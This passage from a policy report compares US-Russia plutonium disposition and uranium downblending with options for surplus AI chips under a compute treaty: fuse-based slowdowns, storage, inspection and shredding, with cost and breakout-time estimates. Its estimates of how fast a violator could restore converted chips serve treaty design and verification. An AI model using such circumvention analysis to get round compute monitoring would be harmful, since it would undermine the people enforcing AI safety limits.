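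Reactors produce plutonium when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. Weapon designers prefer plutonium that is mostly plutonium-239. Plutonium that has spent longer in a reactor contains more plutonium-240, which gives off neutrons that can start the chain reaction too early and weaken the explosion.

Plutonium-240 makes plutonium harder to use in a bomb, but it does not make it unusable in weapons, as uranium-238 can with uranium. *Dealing with Russia's Concerns about the Isotopics of Disposed Plutonium* (Lyman and von Hippel, 2016) quotes a 1997 US government assessment of plutonium from ordinary reactors. According to the assessment, even a simple design using this plutonium could reliably produce an explosion of one or a few kilotons, and an advanced nuclear power could use it to make weapons about as good as those made with weapons plutonium.

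Mixing plutonium with another element does not solve the problem either, because chemists can separate different elements without centrifuges. The US National Academy of Sciences therefore recommended in 1994 that governments put barriers around weapons plutonium to make it as hard to recover as the plutonium in used fuel from commercial power stations. That fuel is so radioactive that people cannot safely approach it without heavy shielding. This recommendation is known as the "spent fuel standard" (Podvig, 2016, *Can the US-Russia Plutonium Disposition Agreement Be Saved?*).

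The academy identified two practical ways to reach the standard. Engineers could mix the plutonium with uranium to make mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel and burn it in a reactor, or immobilise it by locking it into solid blocks with highly radioactive waste. The academy also considered diluting the plutonium with an inert material and burying it, but rejected this because the country that buried it might recover it.

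That option later returned because of cost. The American version mixes the plutonium with "stardust", a substance whose composition is secret, and buries the mixture in a deep salt repository in New Mexico. The table compares this method with MOX, using lifetime costs that the US energy secretary certified in May 2018.

| | Burning as MOX fuel | Diluting and burying |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the plutonium | Some is used up and the rest has more plutonium-240 | Isotopes stay the same |
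| Main barrier to recovery | Intense radiation | Chemical mixture and deep burial |
| Civilian value | Electricity | None |
| Estimated American cost | $49.4 billion | $19.9 billion |

The company building the American MOX plant objected that the two figures rested on different assumptions and that the estimate for burial was too low. Even so, both methods cost billions, whereas Russia earned billions from its uranium. Podvig estimated that the MOX route cost about a million dollars per kilogram of plutonium.

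### The plutonium agreement

In the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement, signed in 2000, the United States and Russia each promised to dispose of at least 34 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium, enough in total for about 17,000 weapons (Reif, 2016, *Russia Suspends Plutonium Agreement*). The original version allowed both MOX fuel and immobilisation. Russia had insisted that plutonium was a valuable fuel and should not be thrown away, while many American experts disliked MOX because they feared it would spread plutonium use in civilian industry.

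The two governments took another ten years to settle the details. In 2010 they changed the plan so that Russia could burn its plutonium in two fast-neutron reactors, the BN-600 and BN-800, which suited its plans for nuclear power. The United States would rely entirely on MOX fuel in ordinary reactors. The State Department's *2000 Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement as amended by the 2010 Protocol* (2010) no longer lists immobilisation but allows any other method that both governments approve in writing.

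The agreement has several rules to stop the disposal from producing new weapons material. Neither country may extract plutonium from the spent fuel until it has disposed of all 34 tonnes. Russia must run the BN-800 so that it uses up more plutonium than it makes. Plutonium counts toward the 34 tonnes only after the other country confirms that the spent fuel meets the technical criteria. Each country must dispose of at least 1.3 tonnes a year, so the work could take 26 years. Plutonium that has reached a disposal plant may never go back into weapons, even after the agreement ends.

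The United States had already begun building its MOX plant at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. In 2007 the Department of Energy approved a cost of $4.8 billion and a completion date of 2016. By August 2016 it expected the plant to cost $17.2 billion and possibly not to be finished until 2048. An independent analysis cited in GAO's *Project Management* (2018) found that the staff overseeing the project had missed early signs of trouble because they had little project management experience. Congress, led by South Carolina's members, kept funding construction until the government cancelled the plant in October 2018, after spending nearly $6 billion.

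Russia did better. The head of Rosatom, its nuclear corporation, claimed it had built its own fuel plant in two and a half years for a little over $200 million, according to Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor.

### Russia's objection that burial could be reversed

The Obama administration proposed switching to diluting and burying the plutonium in February 2016. Two months later Putin complained that Russia had built its facilities and the Americans had not. *Russia raises concerns about changes in U.S. plutonium disposition plan* (2016), by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent nuclear experts, quotes him as saying that burial would "preserve what is known as the breakout potential", because the United States could dig up the plutonium and purify it. A Rosatom spokesman added that only changing the plutonium's isotopic makeup was irreversible.

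Russia was legally right, because the agreement required its written consent to a new disposal method and the United States had announced the change without asking for it. Its technical complaint was weaker. The Department of Energy replied that recovering the buried plutonium would be prohibitively difficult and expensive, and Podvig could not imagine why anyone would mine it when so much other plutonium was available.

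Lyman and von Hippel also point out that Russia's own method was reversible. Russia planned to extract plutonium from its spent fuel for reuse once the agreement allowed it, and that plutonium would still be usable in weapons. They suggested satisfying Russia cheaply by mixing the American plutonium with about seven tonnes of Japanese-owned plutonium, which came from ordinary reactors and was stranded in Britain.

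The agreement defines weapon-grade plutonium as having no more than 0.10 grams of plutonium-240 for each gram of plutonium-239. If the American material was about 93.5% plutonium-239 and 6% plutonium-240, the mixture would have a ratio of

(34 × 0.06 + 7 × 0.232) ÷ (34 × 0.935 + 7 × 0.566) ≈ 0.102.

The material would no longer be classified as weapon-grade, but a skilled designer could use it almost as easily as before. A chip agreement could create a similar loophole if it defined downgraded chips by a speed limit, because an owner could set its chips just below the limit and lose almost no speed.

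By then relations between the two countries were too bad for a technical fix to work. Putin suspended the agreement on 3 October 2016, hours before the United States broke off talks with Russia on the war in Syria. Russia's conditions for resuming the agreement, which had little to do with plutonium, included an end to sanctions over Ukraine, compensation for the damage they had done, and fewer American forces in eight countries that had joined NATO since 2000. The dispute over burial gave Russia a sound legal complaint, but it was probably more a pretext than the main cause of the suspension.

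### The withdrawal and the American change of plan

In October 2025, Russia's parliament approved a law ending the country's participation in the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement. The lower house voted on the 8th and the upper house on the 22nd, according to IPFM's *Law On Denunciation of the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025). Putin signed the law later that month.

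The withdrawal had a limited effect. IPFM's *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025) reports that the agreement had never entered into force, because Russia did not publish the 2011 law that ratified it. The two governments had only been applying it provisionally. Putin's 2016 decree also banned any military use of the 34 tonnes, and IPFM thinks the ban still applies, although another decree could remove it. Russia would hardly need this plutonium for weapons, since the 34 tonnes are only about a quarter of Russia's weapon-grade stock. The larger loss was the chance for international inspectors to watch the disposal.

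The United States has changed its method again. In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to diluting and burying surplus plutonium, except where the government had legal obligations to South Carolina. The US Department of Energy (2026) announced in June that it was negotiating with five companies (Exodys Energy, Flibe Energy, Oklo, SHINE Technologies and Standard Nuclear) that might turn nearly 20 tonnes of the plutonium into fuel or use it in reactor research. The companies would pay for the plants and have to submit security and safeguards plans.

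Kovac (2026), in *Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons*, reports that experts consider the plan risky and that the United States has no reactors designed for MOX fuel. In September, two campaign groups and a person living near Savannah River demanded a public environmental review, according to nuclear-news' *Public Interest Groups Warn National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) on Plutonium Giveaway* (2026).

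If the companies succeed, reactors will change the plutonium's isotopes as Russia wanted, but Russia will have no right under the old agreement to check. Until then, the plutonium stays in storage. Chips awaiting conversion could easily be left in storage too if the conversion method proved too expensive or did not work.

### How fuel differs from a chip doing approved work

Letting owners keep using surplus AI chips has the same appeal as turning weapons material into fuel, because in both cases the owner gives up the dangerous use and keeps a profitable one. The two are less alike in how easily they can be reversed.

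| | Uranium made into fuel | Plutonium burned as MOX | Chip doing approved work |
|---|---|---|---|
| To reverse it | Re-enrich the fuel | Separate the plutonium in a shielded chemical plant | Load different software |
| Does civilian use consume it? | Yes | Partly | No, apart from wear |
| Can a test of the item show its status? | Yes | Yes | No |

Reactors use up their fuel, so each year of civilian use leaves less for anyone to turn back into weapons. But an AI chip used to answer questions for a year can still train a model as fast as before.

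Uranium is also much easier to test than chips. An inspector can measure the enrichment of a sample, and the result stays valid unless somebody runs the uranium through centrifuges. A chip's hardware gives no such lasting evidence of how its owner uses it.

A better nuclear comparison for permitted use is a research reactor that runs on highly enriched uranium. Such reactors do useful scientific work, but their fuel can be used in weapons, so other governments have to trust the guards and the records of the fuel. The United States and Russia agreed in 2010 to study converting six Russian research reactors to less enriched fuel. Reif reports that Russia suspended that deal too in October 2016.

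Storing AI chips under monitoring is roughly equivalent to burying plutonium, since both leave something dangerous intact and temporarily unusable. But a country would need a mine and a chemical plant to recover buried plutonium, while workers could put stored chips back into servers in weeks.

### The chip option closest to downblending

A chip treatment that resembled downblending would leave the chip useful, be reversible only in a factory, and be detectable by a physical test. A firmware limit fails the second condition because new software can remove it. Permanently reducing a chip's arithmetic speed with fuses comes much closer to meeting all three. The chip can still run models, and its owner can regain the lost speed only by getting another chip.

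Unlike diluted uranium, slowed chips can be combined to make up for their lost capacity. No amount of reactor fuel will explode, but seven H100s cut to 15% of their original speed can together do slightly more arithmetic than one intact H100. The parties could make the chips harder to combine by also removing the links between servers and destroying the removed parts.

If engineers did both to the reference stock of one million H100s, and a violator needed 90 days to replace the links, the slowed chips would then take 193 days to complete the illustrative run. The violator would need 283 days in total without new chips, or 121 days with 100,000 new chips a month.

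| Treatment of the reference stock | No new chips | 100,000 new chips a month |
|---|---|---|
| Approved work at full capability | 29 days | 28 days |
| Arithmetic permanently cut to 15% | 193 days | 95 days |
| Arithmetic cut and links removed | 283 days | 121 days |
| Destroyed | Never | 133 days |

If production continued, the double downgrade would delay a violator by only 12 days less than destruction would. Each server could still run a model that fit in the memory of its eight chips, which could hold several hundred billion weights at one byte each. But the downgrade would work only on chips that already had suitable fuses.

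An inference-only chip that nobody could use for training would be an even closer match, because adding more such chips would not help a violator, but none exists yet.

The parties could also use up the chips gradually, as reactors use up fuel. The owner could agree to shred a fifth of the original stock every year, so that all the chips would be gone in five years but those remaining could do useful work until then. By comparison, Russia and the United States had allowed themselves 26 years to dispose of their plutonium. Ordinary wear would be too slow, because if 5% of the chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, 77% would still work after five years.

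The export part of the uranium deal would be harder to copy with chips. The United States could safely buy Russian fuel because it already had all the weapons uranium it needed. An American company that sold surplus H100s to China, or a Chinese company that sold its chips to America, would strengthen its country's rival. Downgraded chips would be safer to sell to countries that had few of their own. If fifty countries each bought 20,000 chips cut to 15% of full speed, each country could do as much arithmetic as 3,000 H100s and would need about 26 years for the illustrative run. To get its stock back, the original owner would have to persuade many governments to return the chips or steal the chips from them. However, each buyer could still exceed the limit in MIRI's draft in about ten days unless engineers also removed the links between chips.

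The plutonium dispute shows the risk of writing rules for any of these methods without agreeing on what makes the result irreversible. American experts judged disposal by how well radiation protected the plutonium, while Russian experts judged it by the isotopes. Burning the plutonium in a reactor met both standards, so the two sides could sign the 2010 amendment without resolving this difference. The disagreement returned as soon as the Americans changed the method, much like the two governments' dispute over converted bombers. Washington and Beijing could avoid the same mistake by agreeing on a restoration test for converted chips before choosing a method.

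Their agreement should also include a fallback agreed in advance. In 2010 the two governments removed immobilisation from the list of approved methods, and six years later the United States needed an alternative to MOX. A chip agreement could require owners to shred any chips they have not converted by a fixed date. Owners would then gain nothing by delaying conversion, and the other parties would not have to approve a new method during a crisis. Engineers could also convert a few thousand chips before anyone signed, to learn what the work costs and whether the conversion lasts.

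## What each choice costs

Russia made money by turning its weapons uranium into fuel, but an agreement on surplus chips would nearly always cost money. This comparison uses the reference stock of one million H100-equivalents, assumes all are H100s, and counts the loss to society as a whole. Compensating the owners would shift that loss to taxpayers without reducing it.

### Money spent and value still to come

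An owner who bought an H100 in 2023 paid about $30,000 for it, according to Epoch AI's figures. That money is already spent whatever happens to the chip, so destroying or idling it loses only the work it would still have done.

Company accounts can hide this difference. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) separates what a company paid for a chip from what the chip will earn in its business, what a buyer would pay for it today, and what the same capability would cost new. Depreciation spreads only the original price over the years the company expects to use the chip. The number of years assumed changes the chip's book value but not the amount of future work lost if it is destroyed. After three years, the 2023 chip has a book value of $15,000 if the company assumes six years of use, and $7,500 if it assumes four.

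Replacing the reference stock would cost roughly $30 billion at H100 prices. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) reports that sellers were asking $25,000 to $35,000 per H100 in July 2026. By Epoch AI's measure, Nvidia's newer GB300 gives 2.33 times as much computing per dollar as an H100 did in 2025, which would put the cost of equal capacity at about $11 billion. Part of that advantage probably comes from faster arithmetic on 4-bit numbers, which H100-equivalents do not count, so the true cost is probably between these two figures. None of these prices includes servers or network equipment.

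Replacement cost measures the loss only if the owner is allowed to buy replacements. If a cap on total capacity prevents this, the loss is the value of the computing work that goes undone.

### What a year's work is worth

Rental prices are the best public evidence of what a chip's work is worth. On 28 November 2026 an H100 rented for $2.95 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that rate, one million H100s rented around the clock would bring in $25.8 billion a year, and each would earn back its $30,000 price in 14 months.

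Other rental prices give different totals. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that actual deals in October were at $2.74, which would bring in $24 billion a year, and that the median advertised rate was $3.53, which would bring in $31 billion. Most customers rent on longer contracts, and one-year contracts cost $2.35 an hour in March, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). That price would bring in $20.6 billion a year.

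Chips also sit idle some of the time, and electricity for the reference stock would cost about $1.1 billion a year at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. A reasonable estimate of the value of the stock's first year of work, after running costs, is therefore roughly $20 billion.

The lost rent depends heavily on which chips the owner gives up. An H200 also counts as one H100-equivalent, but it rented for $6.88 an hour in the same week. At that rate, a million H200s would bring in $60 billion a year. If owners gave up their least valuable chips first, they would lose less than the average rent suggests.

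Current rents may not last, either. H100 rents rose nearly 60% in a year, according to 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026), which also reports that some analysts blame tight credit. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, attributes a jump in the summer to companies being unable to get enough of Nvidia's newer chips. By late November, sellers had a sudden surplus of servers, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. An agreement would also change rents, because a ban on large training runs would remove part of the demand for H100s, which SemiAnalysis notes can still be the cheapest way to do some training.

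### How long chips stay useful

Investors have been arguing about chip lifetimes for more than a year. Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta spread the cost of their AI hardware over roughly five or six years. It also reports the analyst Brightman's argument that the hardware stops paying for itself much sooner. The investor Michael Burry estimates that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, is not persuaded that the companies' estimates are unreasonable.

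Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts the chips' useful life at one to three years, based on technical analyses. H100 rents rose, although a companion article, Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), had predicted that once Nvidia's Blackwell chips became common, H100s in data centres short of power would not be worth running at any rent. SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts at the same price agreed two or three years earlier. CoreWeave has rented out A100s from 2020 under contracts that run into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*.

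Developers stop using a chip for the largest training runs well before it stops being useful. Across five recent chip designs, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the last leading model trained on it, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. The A100 contracts will last about twice as long. An owner who shredded a chip that leading developers no longer wanted could therefore lose several years of ordinary commercial work.

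How much value a stored chip loses depends mainly on how fast the price of computing falls. Astral Codex Ten gives a fall of 30% a year. At that rate, a chip would keep 0.7³, or about 34%, of its replacement value after three years, and the reference stock would be worth $10.3 billion. Epoch AI's data imply a slightly faster fall of 33% a year, because the computing power that a dollar buys has grown by about 49% a year since 2023. The 90% range for that growth is 36% to 66%, which would leave the stock worth between $6.6 billion and $11.9 billion after three years.

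Sealed chips would lose value unevenly. The value for money of AI chips improved by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Blackwell chips arrived. Owners who sealed their chips just before a new generation arrived would lose much more than those who sealed them just after.

### Storing chips and inspecting running ones

Guarded storage for a million AI chips has no market price, so any estimate rests on assumptions. Suppose the owner keeps the chips in their 125,000 servers and each server needs half a square metre of warehouse. At $200 a square metre, the space would cost $12.5 million a year. Four hundred guards, technicians and inspectors at $200,000 each would cost another $80 million. Doubling the total to allow for moving the servers, climate control and repeated testing gives a yearly cost of about $200 million, or $200 per chip. Leaving the chips switched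 off in their racks would save the warehouse rent but occupy data-centre halls and 1.6 gigawatts of power capacity that other equipment could use.

Inspecting running chips costs more, mainly because it slows them down. If reproducible software adds 5% to computing time, as Thinking Machines found, the reference stock would lose about $1 billion of work in the first year. Wiping every rack's memory once a month would take another 3% of its time if each wipe took the 24 hours Amodo first needed, but almost none if it took under an hour.

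The equipment should cost less than the lost time. One guess, published on Astral Codex Ten, is that registering and inspecting chips would raise their price by "a few percent". In a podcast summary, Rodriguez and Cox report that one measure in Plan A would add 0.1 to 1% to the cost of a new data centre. A site for the reference stock would cost about $50 billion, based on scaling up the cost of New Carlisle, so 1% would be $500 million. All these figures assume that the monitoring works.

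### The bill for a three-year agreement

Suppose the computing done by the surplus chips is worth $20 billion in the first year and its value falls by 30% each year after that. Over three years it would be worth $43.8 billion (20 + 14 + 9.8). The table compares each choice with unrestricted use, in billions of dollars.

| Choice | Work lost | Cost of carrying it out | Hardware value lost | Total |
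|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved work under inspection | 3.6 | 0.7 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Arithmetic permanently cut to 15% | 21.9 | Small | 5.1 | 27 |
| Storage, then release | 43.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 44.4 |
| Storage, never released | 43.8 | 0.6 | 10.3 | 54.7 |
| Destruction | 43.8 | Small | 10.3 | 54.1 |

About four fifths of the cost of destroying the chips comes from losing their use during the agreement, and storing them incurs the same loss. A government trying to save money should therefore consider first whether the chips can keep running, and then whether to store or shred the rest. Shredding would cost little compared with destroying chemical weapons.

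The figure for downgraded chips assumes that they keep half their value, based on what customers in China paid for the H20, which is equally slow. Epoch AI puts the H20's computing per dollar at 0.32 times the H100's, which implies a price of about $12,000, or 47% of what an H100 cost in 2025. Those customers may have overpaid because they had few legal alternatives. A slowed H100 would also lack the H20's extra memory, so it might be worth less than half as much as a full-speed H100.

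The inspected stock might lose more value than the table shows. If data centres could run only models registered before the agreement, customers might pay less to rent computing power as those models went out of date. That fall in rents would also reduce the loss from storing or destroying chips.

These figures also can't be safely scaled up to larger surpluses. A million chips are under 2% of the world's stock at the end of 2026, so removing them would hardly affect rents. An equal cap would create a surplus of more than 21 million chips in the United States, and removing that many would make the remaining chips much more valuable, unless the agreement also removed much of the demand.

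### What storage buys

An owner who stores chips pays a small amount each year for the chance to use them again. That chance has what economists call option value, which depends on how likely the chips are to be released, when that happens, and what they are worth by then.

If p is the probability of release after t years, storage is cheaper than destruction when

p × 30 × 0.7ᵗ > 0.2 × t,

with all amounts in billions of dollars. A 10% chance of release after three years is worth about $1 billion, more than the $0.6 billion that storage costs, so the owner should store the chips. The same chance after five years is worth $0.5 billion and costs $1 billion, so shredding is cheaper.

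The table gives the lowest probability of release at which storing the chips is worth the cost. Its last two columns assume that the price of computing falls by only 10% a year, which might happen if an agreement also slowed the development of new chips.

| Years until release | Value, 30% yearly fall | Storage pays above | Value, 10% yearly fall | Storage pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $21 billion | 1% | $27 billion | 1% |
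| 3 | $10.3 billion | 6% | $21.9 billion | 3% |
| 5 | $5 billion | 20% | $17.7 billion | 6% |
| 8 | $1.7 billion | 93% | $12.9 billion | 12% |
| 10 | $0.8 billion | Never | $10.5 billion | 19% |

A released chip is worth more than its replacement value if new ones are hard to get. According to SemiAnalysis, customers in March 2026 had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. An owner who could take chips out of storage would avoid that wait. But if power were scarcer than chips, an old H100 might not be worth running.

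The calculation so far leaves out the risk that the owner breaks the seals. If the chips have a 50% chance of being released after three years, storing them is worth $4.5 billion more than destroying them. But if a breach would do $10 trillion of harm, adding a 1 in 2,200 chance of a breach would cancel that advantage.

Delaying adoption of the technology can also have option value. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, cites a finding by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman that delaying a transformative technology can be best if its harms are irreversible. Shredding a chip is also irreversible, but the loss is much smaller than a disaster because a factory can make a replacement chip.

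### Costs that prices miss

People often get more from AI services than they pay for them. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked representative samples of American adults how much they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots for a month. In March 2026 the average was $124.50 but the median was only $11.40, so a small number of users account for most of the value. Across 115 million users, the average works out to a benefit of $172 billion a year beyond what people paid. By July the annual benefit had reached $183 billion, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*.

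Spread evenly over the roughly 24.5 million H100-equivalents in the United States in mid-2026, that is about $7.5 billion a year for the reference stock. This estimate is crude because many of those chips train models or serve businesses and foreign customers. The loss would be smaller if the owner could move the most important services to other chips. If a government switched off a whole data centre overnight, a hospital that relied on it could suffer harm far greater than what it pays for computing.

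Safety research needs chips too, and its benefits go mostly to people who do not pay for it. Renting 5% of the reference stock for a year would cost about $1.3 billion at November's price. Parties that destroyed their surplus could still reserve other chips for safety researchers, but those researchers would compete with every other user for a smaller supply. Storage is more flexible because inspectors could release a few thousand chips for an approved project.

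The largest thing that chip prices omit is the risk the agreement is meant to reduce. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million when they set safety rules. On that basis, Jones calculates, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person. Jones's model sets the best level of spending on AI risk by multiplying three factors: how much extra spending lowers the risk, how large the risk is, and what a life is worth relative to a year's consumption. Cautious values give

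0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%,

or slightly under 2% of national income a year, without counting future generations. When Jones varied the assumptions over 10 million simulations, the average came to just over 8%. In about a third of them the best amount was zero, because the risk was negligible or spending did little to reduce it, according to Gilson (2026).

### Old chips, warheads and the size of the danger

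One objection to treating chips like warheads is that even very old AI chips can do useful civilian work, while warheads beyond those needed for deterrence have no economic use except as a source of uranium for reactor fuel. The A100 contracts support this, as does the table above, in which shredding a working stock costs $54 billion.

Advocates of destruction can accept all of that and reply that the loss is tiny compared with the danger. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, including AI disasters. If each of 340 million Americans values removing a 1% risk of death at $100,000, removing that risk for all of them is worth $34 trillion. At that rate, destroying the reference stock would be worth the cost if it lowered each person's risk of death by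 about 1 in 63,000. Destroying the stock costs about $10 billion more than storing it and releasing it later. To justify that extra cost, destruction would need to lower the risk by only about 1 in 350,000 more than storage does.

The reply is strong if destruction reduces the danger, but the calculation doesn't show whether it does. Nobody can estimate a change in risk as small as 1 in 350,000, and a small error in either direction would reverse the answer. If factories replaced the chips within months, the reduction might be close to zero. Destruction might even increase the risk if the chips would otherwise have been used for safety research, or if a government rejected an agreement requiring destruction but would have signed one allowing storage. The same arithmetic would also justify other uses of the money. The $10 billion saved by storing the chips would pay for fifty years of guards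 and inspectors at the rate assumed here, or for a great deal of work on monitoring methods that do not yet exist.
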